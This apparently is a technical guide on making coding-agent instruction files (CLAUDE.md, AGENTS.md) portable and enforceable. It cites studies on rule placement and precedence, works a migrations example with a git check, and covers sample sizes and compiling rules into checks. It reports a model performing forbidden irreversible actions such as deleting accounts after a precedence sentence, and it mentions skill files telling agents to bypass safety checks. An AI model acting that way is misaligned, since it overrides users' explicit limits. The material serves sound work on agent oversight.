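A rule's placement is a poor substitute for stating that the rule takes precedence. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, keeping each sentence the same while varying its position, message role and source label. In tasks that required a tool call or writing a file, a policy at the start of the system message prevailed less often than the same labelled text at the start of a user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in all 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode. The cause is uncertain because these models' chat formats also put the tool definitions next to the system text.

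When two conflicting instructions appeared in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. A context file usually reaches the model inside one message, so the model could follow a general instruction near the top instead of a more important rule below it.

Explicit priorities helped, especially when models reasoned before answering. Laddha and colleagues numbered each instruction and told the models that the lower number wins. Among replies that obeyed one of the instructions, Qwen3.5-122B followed this ranking 76% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it. But across all usable replies, no model followed the ranking 95% of the time, even with only two levels of priority. Most instructions were one line long and the experiment included no Claude model, so the rates in Claude Code or Codex CLI could be quite different.

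Giving one set of instructions precedence over everything else can lead a model to take actions the user has forbidden. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested the sentence "the Skill documentation MUST take absolute and total precedence". Without it, one model usually refused irreversible actions that the user's saved preferences forbade, such as deleting accounts or migrating databases. With it, the model went ahead in the great majority of runs, although the sentence doesn't mention safety or permissions. The sentence also didn't reliably establish precedence. In two conditions, a model went against it in 59% and 64% of runs. A precedence sentence should therefore name the files and the conflicts it covers.

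### An example: database migrations

A migration is a file of instructions for changing a database's structure, or schema. Each database normally runs a migration once. If an agent later edits that file, databases that have already run it won't receive the change, while new ones will. A team might therefore adopt the rule "leave existing files in migrations/ unchanged; create a new file for each schema change". These are really two rules, because an agent can obey one and break the other. The team could write them like this:

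```
# Database migrations

- Leave existing files in migrations/ unchanged.
- Create a new file in migrations/ for each schema change.
- In migrations/, these two rules take priority over other project
  instructions, examples in the code and requests to edit an
  existing migration. Put the requested change in a new file.
- These rules do not permit an action that another instruction
  forbids.
```

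The first two lines are direct commands. The third covers the likely conflicts and gives the agent a way to do what the user wants without breaking the rule, which may make the rule easier to obey than one that requires the agent to abandon its task. The last line guards against the side effect that *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* found. Nobody has tested this exact text.

The same text can go in CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and in AGENTS.md for Codex CLI. Claude Code has supported AGENTS.md since September 18, 2026, so a team on a current version may need only one file. A team that keeps both can use a script to check that they are identical. A Claude Code rule file with the path `migrations/**` might work well too, but the team would then have to maintain a different arrangement for Codex CLI.

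This check works in either harness because it looks only at the result:

```
changed=$(git diff --name-only --no-renames --diff-filter=a \
          "$BASE" -- migrations/) && test -z "$changed"
```

`BASE` is the commit the agent started from. Git lists every file in `migrations/` that differs from that commit, except new files, and the check passes if the list is empty. The `--no-renames` option makes Git treat a renamed migration as a deletion and an addition, so renaming an old file fails the check. The agent can still revise a migration it created during the same session.

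The second rule is harder to check. An agent that makes no schema change, or omits the migration, passes the script above. For tasks that need a schema change, the team can also require a new file in `migrations/`, run that migration on a database built from the starting commit, and then run the project's tests. A reviewer has to judge whether the agent put two separate changes in one file.

### Testing the translation

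To find out whether the rules work as well in Codex CLI as in Claude Code, the team needs tasks on which an agent might break them. A request to correct a misspelled column name from the latest migration is a good one, because editing that migration is the shortest fix. The team should run each task with and without the rules in both harnesses. Suppose, for illustration, that agents leave old migrations alone this often:

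| | Without the rules | With the rules | Violations prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 70% | 94% | 80% |
| Codex CLI | 90% | 95% | 50% |

The rates with the rules are almost equal in the two harnesses, but the rules change the agent's behavior much less in Codex CLI, where it mostly behaved well without them. On tasks with a stronger temptation to break the rules, the agent could follow them less often in Codex CLI than in the other harness.

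If the results differ, the team can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. OpenCode runs models from many companies, so it can serve as a bridge:

1. Claude model in Claude Code
2. the same Claude model in OpenCode
3. GPT model in OpenCode
4. the same GPT model in Codex CLI

Each step changes either the harness or the model. A drop between steps 2 and 3 would point to the model, and a drop between steps 3 and 4 to the harness.

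Other differences can go unnoticed. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, every run started from a fresh copy of the project and a dedicated settings folder, which kept out the researchers' own instruction files. They also turned off Claude Code's automatic memory and updates, since a later session might otherwise use notes saved by an earlier one or run in a newer version of the harness.

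The team should also record the first request that each harness sends to the model. Most of it is the harness's own text. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of the instructions inside five coding agents, found that tool definitions alone made up 77% of the request in Claude Code. The recording would show whether the migration rules arrived, whether they arrived twice, and whether the harness's own text contradicts them.

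### How many sessions to run

Tsuchida and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 obeyed a direct command in 78% of sessions and a conditional in 64%. Suppose a team expects a difference of this size between two harnesses. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. The usual approximation for the number of sessions in each group is:

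```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.78 × 0.22 + 0.64 × 0.36) / (0.78 − 0.64)²
  = 7.84 × 0.402 / 0.0196
  ≈ 161
```

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance. The difference is squared in the denominator, so small effects are expensive to detect:

| Rates to tell apart | Sessions per group |
|---|---|
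| 78% and 48% | 37 |
| 78% and 68% | 305 |
| 78% and 73% | 1,156 |

The formula assumes independent sessions, and repeated runs of one task aren't independent. An agent that edits an old migration once will probably do so again on the same task. If the team runs each task three times and the correlation between those runs is 0.5, it needs twice as many sessions, or about 108 tasks with three runs each. Giving both groups the same tasks offsets some of this increase. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends comparing the outcomes task by task, which removes the variation caused by differences in task difficulty.

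A team that translates a specification usually hopes to find no difference in compliance, and a small test will nearly always show none. Twenty sessions in each harness would probably miss a drop from 78% to 64%. To show that a translation lowers compliance by no more than 10 points, the team has to run enough sessions for the confidence interval to exclude a larger drop. If the true rate is 78% in both harnesses, the team needs about 270 independent sessions in each to have an 80% chance of showing this.

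Few teams will run that many sessions for every rule. They can reserve the full test for the rules that would do the most harm if broken, and use a few dozen sessions for the rest to catch a collapse in compliance. It makes sense to start with the weakest model that programmers actually use, because Tsuchida and colleagues found that wording mattered much more for Sonnet 5 than for the more capable Opus 5.

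### Automatic translation

Software can also adapt the text to each harness. *SkVM* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) treats a skill as a program and each pair of model and harness as a different processor. Its compiler breaks down what a skill requires into 26 basic abilities, such as running a command or following a procedure, and gives the model short tests of each. It then rewrites the parts of the skill that require more than the model can do. For example, one skill for making slides used relative file paths, which the target model couldn't resolve, so the compiler inserted absolute paths. Testing a small model this way took about seven minutes and cost three cents.

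The team evaluated SkVM with eight models in three harnesses. With the original skills, the same model's scores in OpenCode and OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, differed by up to 13 points. With the compiled skills, they differed by at most 5 points. The original skills made results worse on 15% of tasks, and the compiled ones did so on 4.5%.

These scores measure whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they obeyed the skills. When a model lacks an ability, SkVM may replace the skill's method with another that gives the same result. For the slide skill, one option was to switch from a Python library to a JavaScript one. If a specification requires the Python library, that switch would complete the task but break the rule. A team using such a compiler should run its checks against the original rules, not the rewritten ones.

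The most common obstacle to reusing a skill may be a poor name or description, rather than a mismatch with the harness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, ran 31 automatic checks on 138,133 public skill files and found that 67.0% had a defect in the name or description that an agent uses to choose a skill, and 52.3% didn't explain when to use it. Only about 6% depended on a particular model, platform or operating system.

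Although 91.8% of the files have at least one defect, some of these defects are harmless, such as repeating the skill's name as a heading, which 44.3% of the files do. Defective descriptions also had only a modest effect on keyword search, which ranked the right skill first 82.6% of the time when its description had a defect and 88.5% when it didn't. Harnesses let a model choose the skill instead, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

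A migrations skill that follows the study's advice would have a description like "Creates database migrations. Use when a task changes the schema." The two essential rules should stay in the context file, and the skill can hold the longer procedure.

The same study tested automatic repair on 200 defective skills. GPT-4o-mini fixed 58.4% of the defects and rarely introduced new ones, but it fixed none of the few instructions to bypass safety checks in the sample.

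### Turning rules into checks

Another way to make a specification portable, suggested by the enforcement view, is to translate its rules into programs once and run them in every harness. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) automates the translation. A language model rewrites each line of a context file as a self-contained rule, using the headings above it for context. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. Another model then writes a Python check for the rule. Some checks inspect the code, some examine which modules import each other, and some intercept a forbidden shell command before it runs. When a check fails, the agent receives an error that names the broken rule and can try again.

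Sharma ran GPT-5.2 in OpenCode on 300 repair tasks from 12 Python projects. The table shows what share of final patches had no detected violation and what share solved the task.

| Condition | Patches without a violation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Context file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Context file and a model that reviews each patch | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Context file and compiled checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

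The 21-point gain over the context file alone is partly a result of the test's design. Violations were counted using ContextCov's own checks, and only agents in the third condition saw the errors those checks reported and had up to five rounds to fix them. Human reviewers confirmed 82.8% of 384 violations that the checks had found in existing code, so some of the patches counted as having violations in the first two conditions were probably fine.

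The experiment shows that an agent can usually fix a violation once it gets a precise error message, and that fixing violations didn't reduce the number of tasks solved. The small increase in solved tasks is less certain, because its p-value of 0.031 doesn't account for the three comparisons Sharma made. General criticism from a language model was a poor substitute for the checks, since it left more violations than the context file alone.

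Checks on single actions can miss a skipped step. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) turned customer-service policies into flowcharts and had a separate model track the agent's position in them. This raised the share of telephone-support tasks that GPT 5.4 solved in all four attempts from 19% to 61%, while a guard that checked only the agent's changes to accounts reached 20%. On a smaller set of the same tasks, putting the flowchart in the agent's own prompt reached 33%, compared with 68% for the separate model. The team reports that the flowcharts also worked, unchanged, with agents based on Claude and Gemini models.

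### What conversion can get wrong

A check is only as accurate as the conversion that produced it. By design, ContextCov converts unclear rules into strict checks, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project, even if the team meant the rule for only one folder. Sharma argues that such false alarms prompt the team to clarify its rules. Until it does, the agent has to follow a stricter rule than the team intended.

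Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) show in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* why a high blocking rate can mislead. They used a language model to convert an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records into Cedar, a language for access rules. Earlier researchers had programmed 23 of those rules by hand. A parser checked the generated code for syntax errors and contradictions, and a second model judged whether the code matched the policy. Mondl and colleagues then replayed records of earlier sessions through the code.

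The generated code blocked 94% to 100% of sessions in which an agent tried to change a record, including those with ordinary requests. Many of those blocks may have been correct, since the policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before every change. But a faulty conversion that blocked every change would have scored just as well. Agents in a replay can't respond to a block, so the test doesn't show whether they could have complied and finished their work. Cedar also evaluates each request separately, which makes rules about the order of actions hard to express. It also can't stop an agent from writing something false in a conversation.

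Many rules can't easily be checked from the finished files. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, a model counted 44.0% of instructions as checkable, but a researcher's review of a sample put the share at 27.7%. Of the selected instructions, 62.9% received an accepted script, and 71.3% of sampled scripts were correct. Multiplying the 27.7% by these two rates suggests that fully automatic conversion would yield a correct check for about one instruction in eight, though only roughly, because the three rates come from different samples. Security rules received scripts less often than average, at 48.5%.

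Some of the remaining rules need a different kind of check. A hook or a session log can show whether the agent ran the linter, but a reviewer has to judge whether it followed "Keep functions readable."

A team can catch many bad conversions by testing each check on a few small diffs before relying on it. For the migrations rule, a diff that adds a file should pass, while diffs that edit, delete or rename an old one should fail. If a converter misread "leave existing files unchanged" as a ban on all changes in `migrations/`, the check would reject the diff that adds a file, exposing the mistake. A person should choose these examples, because many faulty scripts in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* passed examples that a model had written.
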